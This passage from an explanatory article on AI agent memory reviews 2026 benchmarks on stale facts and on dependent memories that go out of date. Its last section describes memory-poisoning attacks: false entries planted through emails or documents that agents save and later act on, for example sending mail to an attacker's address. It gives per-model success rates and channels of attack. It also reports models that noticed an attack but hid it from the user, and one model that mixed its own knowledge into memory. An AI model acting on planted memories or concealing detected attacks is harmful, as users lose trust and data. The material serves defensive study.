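Both companies had a person between the AI system and the harmful change. Clayton said Meta's employee knew the reply came from a bot, because the footer had a disclaimer and the employee had acknowledged it in the thread. The employee followed the advice anyway. Knowing that a bot wrote an answer isn't enough to judge whether the answer is right. A list of the documents behind it, with their dates, would have given the employee something to check.

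Clayton also said that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". That is probably true, but people usually ask for technical help because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to notice a mistake in it. Amazon's engineer may have been in the same position. A person is a much better safeguard when they have information the AI system lacks, such as the live system's current settings, and enough time to look at it.

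In both cases the person also supplied permissions that the AI system may not have had. ITPro quotes Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, as saying that Meta's agent didn't need privileged access to cause a breach, because "It just needed a human to trust its output." Even if a company denies an agent every permission to change access rights, an employee who has those permissions can still carry out the agent's advice. A rule that covers only the agent's tool calls would miss the employee's change, but a rule on the access system would apply whether an agent or an employee made it.

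## StaleBench: when memory search returns the old version of a fact

Unlike editing a wiki page, adding a new fact to an agent's memory often leaves the old one in place. If the refund shop had stored "return window: 30 days" in June without removing the spring entry, the agent's memory would have held both, and a search for the return window could have retrieved either.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, measures how often memory searches return the old version of a fact and compares ways to prevent it.

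### Why search can't tell old from new

Agents usually search memory by similarity. A model turns the question and each stored entry into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the search ranks the entries by how closely their embeddings match the question's. Cosine search, a common version, treats each embedding as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions.

In Murshed's example about the cyclist Peter Sagan, an agent stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Someone then asks which team Sagan plays for now. Both entries name Sagan and mention playing for a team, so they match the question about equally well. They differ only in the team, which the question can't name because the person doesn't know it. The word "now" doesn't help, since neither entry has a date.

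Chance differences in wording then decide which version ranks first, so if a fact has had *v* versions, the search should put the current one first about 1/*v* of the time. Facts in StaleBench have 2.1 versions on average, which predicts a rate of about 0.48, and Murshed measured 0.464. The search did worst on the facts that had changed most, with a rate of 0.289 for those with three or more versions.

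### How the benchmark works

The facts come from TempLAMA, a dataset that lists the years in which each fact was true, based on Wikidata, a public database. Murshed selected 892 facts that had exactly one value in each year from 2010 to 2020 and changed at least once. He used 424 to tune the methods and 468 to test them.

A program writes each version of a fact as a sentence and sends the sentences to the memory system in order of date. It then asks for the current value of each fact. The right answer is Wikidata's value for the final year, so it doesn't depend on any system in the test. Three measures describe the search results:

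- **current@1** is the share of questions for which the top result gives the current value of the right fact.
- **stale@1** is the share for which the top result gives an outdated value of the right fact.
- **contamination@5** is the share for which the top five results include both a current and an outdated version of the fact.

A low contamination@5 is good only if current@1 is high, because a search that returns nothing but old versions also has zero contamination.

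Most of the facts are about things like sports teams, coaches, employers and political offices. They are simpler than many facts in a company's records, and the sentences follow templates. Murshed also left out facts that never changed, so his error rates don't measure how often an ordinary agent's memory fails. The test ends with an answer to a question, and no agent pays a refund or changes a record based on that answer.

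Similar errors occur with technical facts. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tests retrieval on changes to code, configuration settings, software versions and APIs. When it had to answer, a model using ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time. The rate was lowest for software versions, probably because a model can pick the higher version number as the newer one.

### A better top result can lead to a worse answer

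Cosine search put an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions. Murshed then reranked the two best matches to put the one with the later date first. This doubled current@1 to 0.925. For facts with three or more versions, it reached only 0.533, because the current version was often not among the two best matches.

Murshed also tested methods that overwrite an old entry when a new version arrives. One treats a statement as an update if its embedding is close enough to that of an existing entry. Another uses a list of subjects to look for the same full name. For each method, he gave the top five results, without dates, to two language models, qwen2.5:14b and GLM-4.6, and checked their answers.

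| Method | current@1 | contamination@5 | Correct answers, Qwen | Correct answers, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine search | 0.464 | 0.974 | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Cosine search, reranked by date | 0.925 | 0.974 | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Overwriting, similarity threshold | 0.859 | 0.137 | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Overwriting, exact name match | 0.972 | 0.000 | 97.9% | 97.4% |

Reranking made Qwen's answers much worse, even though the top result was usually right. The old version was still among the five results, and Qwen tended to answer with whichever version came last. Because the prompt listed the best result first, reranking moved the current version further from the end. When Murshed reversed the list, Qwen's accuracy with reranking rose from 32.9% to 70.3%. The order made little difference to GLM, but old versions still lowered its accuracy.

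To isolate the effect of the old versions, Murshed compared two methods that returned the same top result for all 468 questions. Both looked up the subject named in the question and sorted its entries by date, but one kept every version in memory and the other overwrote old ones. Both had a current@1 of 0.989. Qwen answered 32.7% of questions correctly when old versions were kept and 98.3% when they were overwritten, a gap of 65.6 points. For GLM the gap was 29.5 points.

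A test that checks only the top search result would rate these two methods as equally good, but a refund agent could put 60 in the refund call with one method and 30 with the other.

The gap nearly disappeared when the prompt included the year of each entry. Qwen scored 98.3% with both methods, and GLM scored 95.7% and 97.2%. If the dates are reliable, showing them to the model is a simple alternative to removing old entries. Both models are well behind the best of 2026, and a stronger one might better handle conflicting entries without dates.

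### When the model prefers the old fact

In the October 2026 workshop paper *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues found that a model can choose the old version of a fact even when it can see which version is newer. They numbered the statements and told the model that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same fact. For each of 74 questions, they gave it the latest statement and three unrelated ones. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the old version, which kept the amount of text about the same.

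The swap cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where a right answer became wrong, the model gave the old value.

In a separate test with 100 questions, Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%. The search had found the latest statement every time, even at the lower limit, so the extra text mostly made that statement harder for the model to use.

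These results seem to conflict with Murshed's finding that dates nearly solve the problem. One reason is probably that the newer statements in the workshop paper are often false in the real world. For instance, one names Thomas Kyd instead of Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The old value is then also what the model learned in training, which can also push it toward that value. The paper acknowledges that its experiment can't separate the two effects. A model is unlikely to have learned a particular shop's return window, so the effect might be weaker for company records.

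### Overwriting and invalidating

A system that detects a new version of a fact can *overwrite* the old entry, which deletes it, or *invalidate* it, which keeps it but marks it as no longer valid. After invalidation, the search is supposed to put valid entries first.

With exact name matching, invalidation and overwriting performed equally well in StaleBench, both with a current@1 of 0.972 and no contamination. Invalidation needed about twice the space because it kept all 995 entries, while overwriting kept 467.

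The extra space is useful when the system replaces the wrong entry. The similarity-threshold method overwrote entries 482 times, and 73 of those overwrites replaced an entry about a different fact, which removed 26 facts from memory entirely. Invalidation would have kept the wrongly marked entries, so somebody could restore them. Search results were slightly worse with invalidation, though, with a current@1 of 0.821 against 0.859 for overwriting, because a wrongly invalidated entry ranks below the one that replaced it.

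Old entries can also be useful as history. When the refund shop traces its wrong approvals, an invalidated entry would show that the agent had once stored the 60-day window. Overwriting the entry would have erased that window from memory. Neither invalidating nor overwriting an entry corrects other memories that depend on it.

### Recognising the same fact

Both approaches require the system to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. Exact name matching does this almost perfectly when every sentence uses the full name, but people often use a full name once and a shorter one afterwards. Murshed therefore repeated the test with later statements that said "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard". With short names wherever possible, current@1 fell sharply:

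| How the system recognises an update | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name match | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.859 | 0.513 |
| Similar spelling | 0.968 | 0.714 |
| List of known short names | 0.972 | 0.776 |
| Perfect recognition | 0.979 | 0.827 |

Exact matching failed to connect "Ebrard" with "Marcelo Ebrard", so it stored the versions as separate facts and left the old ones in place. Even perfect name matching lost some accuracy, because a search for the full name is less likely to find an entry that contains only the short one.

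Murshed recovered most of the loss by also matching the name in the question, instead of relying on embeddings to find the entry. This raised the spelling method's score from 0.714 to 0.831 and that of the method with a list of short names from 0.776 to 0.912. But the list of subjects contained only those in the test, and when Murshed expanded it to 2,995, the improved spelling method lost about 20 points. Matching by spelling also can't connect a nickname such as VR46 to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi.

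A language model, GLM-4.6, did not do better when Murshed showed it each new statement with four stored candidates and asked which one, if any, was about the same fact. Current@1 was 0.846 with full names and 0.459 with short ones. The right entry was usually among the four, but the model often failed to link it to the new statement. The model had no list of names, and Murshed tried only one prompt, so a better setup might improve the result.

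The opposite mistake is to treat two different facts as versions of one. StaleBench rarely tests this, because its 468 test facts concern 467 different subjects. *TASK Memory* (2026) includes a test with several facts about each subject, in which matching on the subject alone wrongly retired 47% of the memories. For example, if a shop allowed 30 days to return clothes and 14 to return electronics, a system that matched only the words "return window" might treat the second rule as a replacement for the first.

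### What Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem did

Murshed also tested three software packages that developers use to give agents memory. He ran them on 150 of the facts, and Qwen answered from the top five results. For LangMem, he tried two models to manage the memory.

| System | What happens when a fact changes | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine search | Keeps every version | 57.3% | 42.7% |
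| Mem0 0.1.118 | Adds, updates or deletes entries | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | Only adds entries | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | Invalidates old entries, but search ignores this | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid entries first | Invalidates old entries, and search uses this | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem with Qwen | Rewrites similar entries and adds a new one | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem with GLM | Often combines versions into a history | 61.3% | 41.3% |

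Mem0 removed its update step between the two releases. In the older one, a language model compared each new fact with stored entries and could change or delete them. The newer release turned 329 statements into 857 entries and never updated any. When Qwen managed its memory, the older release sometimes labelled an entry as updated but left the old text in place. Current@1 was 0.913 based on the labels, but 0.573 when Murshed checked the text itself.

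Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the company made the change deliberately because overwriting sometimes erased important information. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, for example, an agent may need both cities to understand what "your old neighborhood" means. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, the search now ranks current information higher instead. The results don't show the date signals behind that ranking as separate fields. A developer can see when Mem0 created an entry, but this may differ from when the fact became true.

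Mem0 reports that its hosted service improved from 79.5 to 93.6 on questions about updated knowledge in LongMemEval, a memory benchmark. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, it scored only 35.7 and 32.5 for resolving contradictions. The hosted service includes features that the open-source version lacks, so these scores don't directly contradict Murshed's. Mem0 has also released newer open-source versions than the one he tested.

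**Graphiti** is the open-source engine behind Zep, a memory service for agents. When a new statement contradicts a stored one, Graphiti marks the old entry as invalid. In Zep's example, Maria's promotion to senior manager invalidates the entry that calls her a junior manager. This step mostly worked in Murshed's test, where Graphiti invalidated 157 entries for 179 changes. But its default search ignored the marks and ranked an invalid entry above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. Putting valid entries first raised current@1 from 0.347 to 0.833 without changing what Graphiti had stored.

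Developers can filter out invalid entries, but the filter is off by default. Zep's hosted service, which Murshed did not test, gives the model the dates between which each fact was valid. Judging by his results with dates, this should help. However, *Ground Truth First* (2026) found that a model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when it saw old and new versions as separate dated entries, and 79 when it saw the history described in ordinary sentences. So keeping the history is less of a problem than presenting it in a way that lets the model mistake an old value for a current one.

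**LangMem**, from the software company LangChain, behaved differently depending on the model that managed its memory. Qwen usually replaced old values. GLM often wrote short career histories that listed every team with its dates, and a quarter of the top entries mentioned years after 2020, which the input did not cover. For Sagan, GLM added a later team that he did ride for but that no statement had mentioned. GLM had mixed its own knowledge into the memory, and a later reader could not tell it from the facts the system had received.

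Murshed got the best result from ERASE, a published method that he rebuilt from its description. For each new statement, a model reviews the five most similar entries and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. Qwen answered 98.0% of questions correctly when GLM made these decisions and the statements used full names. When Qwen made the decisions, the system also deleted facts unrelated to the new statement, and for 13.3% of facts no version remained in the search results.

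### When dates or arrival order are wrong

Reranking relies on correct dates, while simple overwriting assumes that the last version to arrive is the newest. When Murshed shuffled the dates, current@1 for reranking fell from 0.925 to 0.484, and overwriting was unaffected. When he shuffled the order of arrival instead, the score for overwriting with exact name matching fell from 0.972 to 0.472, and reranking was unaffected.

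In practice, an old report might arrive after a newer one. When this happened for a quarter of the facts, current@1 for overwriting fell to 0.729. Contamination remained at zero because the old version had replaced the new one, so the model received only the wrong value.

The refund shop could have this problem if a program imported an old copy of its policy page in July. The agent would store "60 days" again and overwrite the correct 30. A rule that accepts only newer versions would prevent this if the entry carried the policy's date, but not if it carried the import date. Zep records both when a fact was true and when the system stored it. But it has to infer when a fact became true, which may be hard to do from an old page with no date.

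All of these methods also need the new version to be in the agent's memory. In the original refund example, nobody added the 30-day window, so the search would have returned 60 days however well it handled conflicts.

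## STALE and PACMI: when other memories depend on the outdated one

Overwriting an old memory works only if a new version of the same fact arrives. Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that she lives in Seattle. The assistant stores her address, a note that the Ballard gym is the closest, and a plan to train there on Tuesdays before work. In June she asks for help setting up electricity and internet at her new apartment in Portland.

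She never says she has left Seattle, so her message contradicts the stored address only by implication. It doesn't mention the gym or the plan. A system that looks for newer versions of each fact might replace the address, but it would find nothing newer about the gym. If she asks in July what to do on Tuesday morning, the assistant could send her to a gym in another state.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, in which a later statement makes an earlier memory invalid without denying it, correcting it or calling it out of date. Its May 2026 benchmark has 400 such conflicts and 1,200 questions.

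### How STALE tests for implicit conflicts

Half of the scenarios are same-fact conflicts, like the Seattle address and the Portland apartment. The other half are propagated conflicts, in which a change to one fact undermines another. In the paper's main example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop suggesting cycling, even though nobody brings it up again.

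Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each pair of statements sits in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, in which the other conversations cover unrelated topics. Chao and colleagues then ask three questions:

- **Direct question** (state resolution): does the user still commute by bike? An answer passes if it recognises that this may have changed.
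- **False premise** (premise resistance): since the user rides every day, can the assistant write a bike maintenance plan? An answer passes if it notices the outdated assumption.
- **Everyday request** (implicit policy adaptation): can the assistant suggest a commute for this week? An answer passes if the plan suits someone with a broken leg.

Another language model graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and in most of the disagreements it had rejected a good answer.

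| System | Same fact: direct | Same fact: premise | Same fact: request | Propagated: direct | Propagated: premise | Propagated: request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 41% | 1.5% | 42% | 25% | 1.5% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
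| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% | 1% | 22% | 3.5% | 0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10% | 0% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 6.0% |
| CUPMEM | 91% | 78% | 32% | 89% | 75% | 43% | 68.0% |

The last four rows are memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Six other systems scored between 2.6% and 14.6%. The strongest models in the test date from February and March 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

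Chao and colleagues draw three conclusions from these scores. First, models can recognise that a memory is outdated without applying the update. Qwen3.5-27B passed 76% of the direct questions about same-fact conflicts, but only 39% of the everyday requests. Second, models tend to accept a question's assumptions. Even Gemini-3.1-pro fell from 92% to 30% when the question presupposed the old fact. Third, nearly every system did worse on propagated conflicts than on same-fact ones.

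The premise scores may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A bike needs maintenance even if its owner has a broken leg, so simply writing the plan isn't unreasonable. Some of the implications are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who lived in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has moved, though the user could be travelling. A cautious answer could still pass, because it only has to include the possibility that the old fact no longer holds.

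The failures of LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, show that finding the new information isn't enough. Its search returned the new statement for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but 99% of the answers in those cases were wrong. LightMem also rarely flagged the conflict when the new statement first arrived. The three closest entries in memory included the outdated one 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update.

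Models struggle even when the conversation states the dependency. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) used conversations that include rules, such as which medicine a user should switch to if a health condition changes. After the change, six memory systems running on gpt-4.1-mini gave the right new value in 3% of cases on average. When no rule supplied a new value and the right answer was "uncertain", they averaged 1%. Giving one system a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked out the new value as it wrote to memory, produced the largest improvement, but this closed only part of the gap and cost about 70 times as much.

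### CUPMEM: settling conflicts at the time of writing

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM on the same principle. It checks old memories when new information arrives, so that the model answering a later question doesn't have to sort out the conflict. In the gym example, it would work roughly like this:

1. CUPMEM extracts the news about Portland and files it under "location and living", one of ten fixed headings.
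2. It updates the entry that covers the same fact, the Seattle address.
3. It predicts which other headings the change could affect. A move can affect routines, so it collects the training plan and other old entries from there, plus a limited number from elsewhere.
4. A language model decides whether to keep each collected entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.

"Unknown" is probably right for the user's gym, since they may have joined a new one without saying so. CUPMEM marks stale entries as invalid instead of deleting them, and it checks each question for assumptions that depend on those entries.

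This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gains on questions with false premises. CUPMEM did worse on everyday requests, which require making a good plan without the old gym rather than just rejecting it. It scored only 32% and 43% on these, well below Gemini-3.1-pro without a memory system.

Every question in STALE concerns a fact that has changed. A system that doubted all its memories would therefore do well on the direct questions and the questions with false premises, and the scores don't measure how often CUPMEM withdraws entries that are still true.

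In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently tested CUPMEM on some of the propagated conflicts, adapted to a setting where an agent rejoins a team after an absence. With a Qwen model, CUPMEM scored 80.6% overall and 75% on everyday requests, so its weak performance on those requests in the original test may be largely due to GPT-4o-mini. Their own method, TRACE, scored 58.9% but used about a quarter as many tokens.

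CUPMEM's headings cover personal matters such as health, work and family. A refund agent would need different headings, and someone would have to predict which kinds of company records affect each other.

### PACMI: following the links between memories

PACMI, a method from October 2026, follows recorded links between memories. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*PACMI*, 2026) tested it on 100 cases, each with six memories and three questions. The first three memories form a chain in which M1 supports M2, and M3 uses M2. The other three don't depend on the chain and remain valid.

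In the gym example, M1 is the Seattle address, M2 is the note that the Ballard gym is closest, and M3 is the training plan. M4 could be the user's preference for exercising before work. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. PACMI adds the new evidence, "the user now lives in Portland", and marks every memory as *active*.
2. It ranks the old memories by how well they match the evidence and keeps up to six. With only six in each case, it drops none.
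3. A language model labels how the evidence relates to each memory, for example as an update, a contradiction, a refinement or unrelated. Fixed rules then check the labels. M1 is labelled an update.
4. PACMI marks M1 as *superseded* and puts it in a queue. M2 and M3 can't enter the queue at this step because they depend on other memories.
5. It takes M1 from the queue and follows the "supports" link to M2. It marks M2 as *needs verification* and adds it to the queue.
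6. It takes M2 from the queue and follows the "used by" link to M3, which it marks as *historical only* and adds to the queue.
7. M3 has no further links, so the queue empties and PACMI stops. M4, M5 and M6 are still active.

If two routes lead to the same memory, PACMI keeps the stronger mark. Superseded is the strongest mark and active is the weakest. PACMI doesn't delete any memories. For questions about the present, its search adds 0.12 to an active memory's score and subtracts 0.22 from a superseded memory's score. For questions about the past, superseded memories get a bonus instead, so the agent can still say where the user used to live. Before the agent answers, a separate premise check compares the question with the superseded facts.

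The marks depend only on the type of link. If the user had moved only two streets away, the Ballard gym might still be the closest and the plan still sensible, but PACMI would mark both the same way. The published algorithm has no step that restores the plan once someone has confirmed the gym note.

### PACMI's scores

| Method | Questions about the present | False premises | Questions about the past | All |
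|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Rewriting memories in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Simplified CUPMEM, no propagation | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| Linked notes, based on A-MEM | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| PACMI without propagation | 99% | 91% | 99% | 96% |
| PACMI without the premise check | 100% | 50% | 100% | 83% |

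PACMI made three errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of that advantage came from the premise check, without which PACMI made 50 errors. Without propagation, the part that follows the chain, it made 11 errors, but the difference between 11 and three could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Propagation could help only a little because the agent saw five of the memory's seven entries for each question, and the new evidence was among them 98.7% of the time. In a memory with thousands of entries, the agent would more often see the training plan without the news about Portland.

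PACMI wrongly invalidated 0% of good memories, but so did every other method that marks memories as outdated. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that the benchmark can't really test for this error, because it has no memory that depends on the outdated one and is still true. It has no case like the gym two streets away.

PACMI also received the links between memories from the benchmark's annotations, while the methods based on similarity search and linked notes did not. In the cases the paper describes, the new evidence explicitly contains the new value, such as San Francisco as the user's current city. This makes it much easier to notice that something has changed, which is the hardest step in STALE.

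### Too little invalidation and too much

An agent that invalidates too few outdated memories can perform worse than one with no memory. *TEPA* (2026) describes a test in which the stored information completely reversed. Without the step that revokes old memories, the agent performed worse than one that remembered nothing.

Invalidating too many memories loses valid knowledge, and an overall accuracy score can hide that loss. In one of the tests by Xiong and colleagues, a returning agent that discarded its whole memory rejected all of the stale information but kept none of the valid information. With a Qwen model, its overall accuracy was 96.4%, slightly higher than TRACE's 94.3%, although TRACE kept 96.0% of the valid information and rejected 98.8% of the stale information.

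The choice is easier if the system can send a doubtful memory for checking instead of deleting it. Let *p* be the chance that the memory is now false, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *c* the cost of a check. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

For a $120 refund and a two-cent check, that means whenever *p* is above 1 in 6,000. But some checks are more burdensome. A laboratory test takes time, and a user will soon tire of confirming her preferences.

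*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off. In its simulated tasks, an agent publishes items such as software libraries and remembers which ones passed verification. Later, a notice withdraws something an item depends on, such as the key used to sign it. The notice names only the key, so nothing directly contradicts the memory "library passed", which was true when recorded.

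When the agent stores a result, their method, Tether, records what that result depends on. If any of those dependencies later fails, Tether shows the result as unsettled, and the agent usually checks it again. The table covers items that failed because of something they depend on, except the last column, which averages over all items.

| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
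| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain facts, with all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Withdrawing everything after a failure was as safe as Tether but needed about a third more checks. Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the passing results that were still valid, because it requires a new check whenever anything in the chain has a newer version. Those mistakes added checks but didn't cause the agent to publish a failing item.

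### Longer chains and real actions

STALE has one conflict per scenario and PACMI's chain has two links, but the publishing tasks include longer chains. With plain memory, the share of failing items the agent published rose with their distance from the failure, from 55% at one link to 61% at two and 71% at three or more. With Tether, the share stayed below 1% at every distance.

That result depends on recording nearly every link, because a longer chain is more likely to have a gap. If a system independently misses 5% of links, a three-link chain has a gap 14% of the time. If it misses 20%, the chain has a gap 49% of the time. When Wang, Wu and colleagues removed 20% of the links, Tether published 21.2% of the failing items.

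Ordinary conversations may well leave such gaps. Tether's language model recorded 99.8% of the links when the user stated them in the same message as the request for verification. When the user stated some of them in a separate session, the share of failing items published rose to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on which session came first. With a weaker Qwen model, that share reached 30% even when the links and the request were in the same message.

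The system also has to recognise the original failure. Wang, Wu and colleagues replayed 24 real security advisories for software written in Go. When a user mentioned an advisory only in passing, giving a range of affected versions, the agent, with or without Tether, published about two thirds of the versions the advisory covered.

None of these studies let an agent act on a live system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that STALE tests whether an agent knows a value is stale, not whether it withholds a tool call based on that value. It adds that MEME doesn't test whether an agent reverses the effects of a value that somebody later deletes. The publishing tasks count actions, but they are simulated, and the agent never has to recall an item it has already published.

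The refund shop would need that last ability. With recorded links from the 60-day entry to the approvals and supplier claims, the shop could see which ones to reverse, but somebody would still have to reverse them.

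## Planted memories: what the poisoning experiments found

The Seattle address and the shop's 60-day return window were true when the agent saved them. But an attacker can get an agent to save something false without having access to its memory, because agents save parts of what they read.

### From an email to a later action

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an office assistant that reads its user's email. An attacker sends a message claiming that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant saves the claim. When the user later asks it to email the colleague, the assistant retrieves the false address and sends the email to the attacker instead.

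The agent reads outside content, saves something from it, and retrieves it in a later session as its own knowledge. In that session, the user's request is genuine, and the agent makes one well-formed call to a tool it is allowed to use. That call would pass a step limit, a cost cap and a rule on permitted tools. A filter that scans the session's incoming text for hidden instructions would find nothing, because the attacker's message arrived earlier and is no longer in the context window. If the call sends an email to the attacker's address, a rule that accepted only addresses from the company directory would stop it, as long as the attacker couldn't change the directory.

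Torres and colleagues tested five agents on four models. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it took effect about 60% of the time.

### How often an attack gets all the way

An attack works only if the agent saves the planted entry, retrieves it and acts on it:

*P*(success) = *P*(saved) × *P*(retrieved, if saved) × *P*(used, if retrieved)

The rate can therefore be high at one step but low overall. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured the steps separately in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026). They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the entry does nothing until a relevant task comes up.

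The researchers built 700 test cases, each combining an ordinary document, such as a news article or a legal filing, with a false memory about the user. In 500 cases, the memory was meant to change the assistant's answers, for example by inventing a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does with its tools. They tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions without the document. Half of the tasks in these sessions were close to the planted topic and half were unrelated to it.

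The table covers the memories aimed at agents' actions, with later tasks close to the planted topic.

| Model | Saved, model controls memory | Saved, separate memory manager | Retrieved, if saved | Used, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
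| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

For unrelated tasks, the retrieval rate fell to between 13% and 18%, and the usage rate fell to between 6% and 17%. A planted entry works best, and looks least out of place, when it looks like useful background for the task.

The last two columns are conditional rates. Pulipaka and colleagues gave every model the same number of planted entries in the second stage, however few it had saved in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 60% of the entries it retrieved, but it saved so few that only about 4% of attacks (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60) would succeed at every stage. When measured end to end, attacks succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related agent tasks, depending on the model, and 41% to 74% of the time when they targeted the assistant's answers. On unrelated tasks, the success rate never exceeded 5%.

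These rates depend on the attacker's skill. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to improve the wording of their attack. GPT-5.4 saved 99.4% of the planted memories meant to change its answers when they used the improved wording, compared with 3.0% for an older attack. They also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. The attacks worked 24 times each on ChatGPT and Claude, and 22 times on Kimi. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so these counts confirm that the attack works outside the laboratory but don't estimate how often.

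In the agent-action set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 61% of the cases where it saved nothing, often telling the user that the document contained a hidden instruction. The other models openly refused in 15% or fewer of such cases. Kimi and GPT-5.5 sometimes identified the attack in their reasoning but answered the question without mentioning it, which left the user with no reason to distrust the document.

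Companies have since released newer models than most of these six, including the GPT-5.6 family used in the two most recent experiments below.

### Four ways into memory

How easily an agent saves planted content depends on its design as well as its model. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels into long-term memory:

- **Explicit instructions.** Text in a document or message tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
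- **A standing policy.** The developer's prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the context window fills up or a session ends, the model summarises the session, and the runtime stores the summary.
- **Skills.** The agent turns a task it has finished into a procedure for similar tasks.

They trace the risk in these channels to nine weaknesses. Two are limits of the model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Another two are faults in the prompts: vague rules about what to save, and summaries that treat all sources alike. The other five concern the software around the model:

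- nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and storage;
- trusted and untrusted text share one context window;
- outside content can influence when compaction happens;
- nothing checks a new skill;
- an agent that refines its own skills may build later versions around a planted step.

In June 2026, Dash and colleagues tested these channels on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model. Averaged over the types of attack, Hermes saved the planted content 66.7% of the time and OpenClaw 34.3%. Once saved, the content influenced a later session in 64.7% of cases on Hermes and 17.4% on OpenClaw. Multiplying these averages suggests that roughly 43% of attacks on Hermes and 6% on OpenClaw succeeded at both steps.

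Both agents ran the same model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also adds its stored memory to the prompt of every new session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when it decides to search. The difference was largest for false statements that look like ordinary facts, of which Hermes saved 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%. The settings that make an agent remember more also make it easier to poison, though MPBench doesn't measure how much useful information OpenClaw loses by saving less.

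### What happens over many sessions

Most of these tests cover only one later session. In *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed agents through longer sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted text in one tool result, then let the agent continue with its remaining tasks, saving new memories after each. They ran the 155 sequences on five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model.

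| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks the attacker steered | The same, mixed tasks and a well-filled memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

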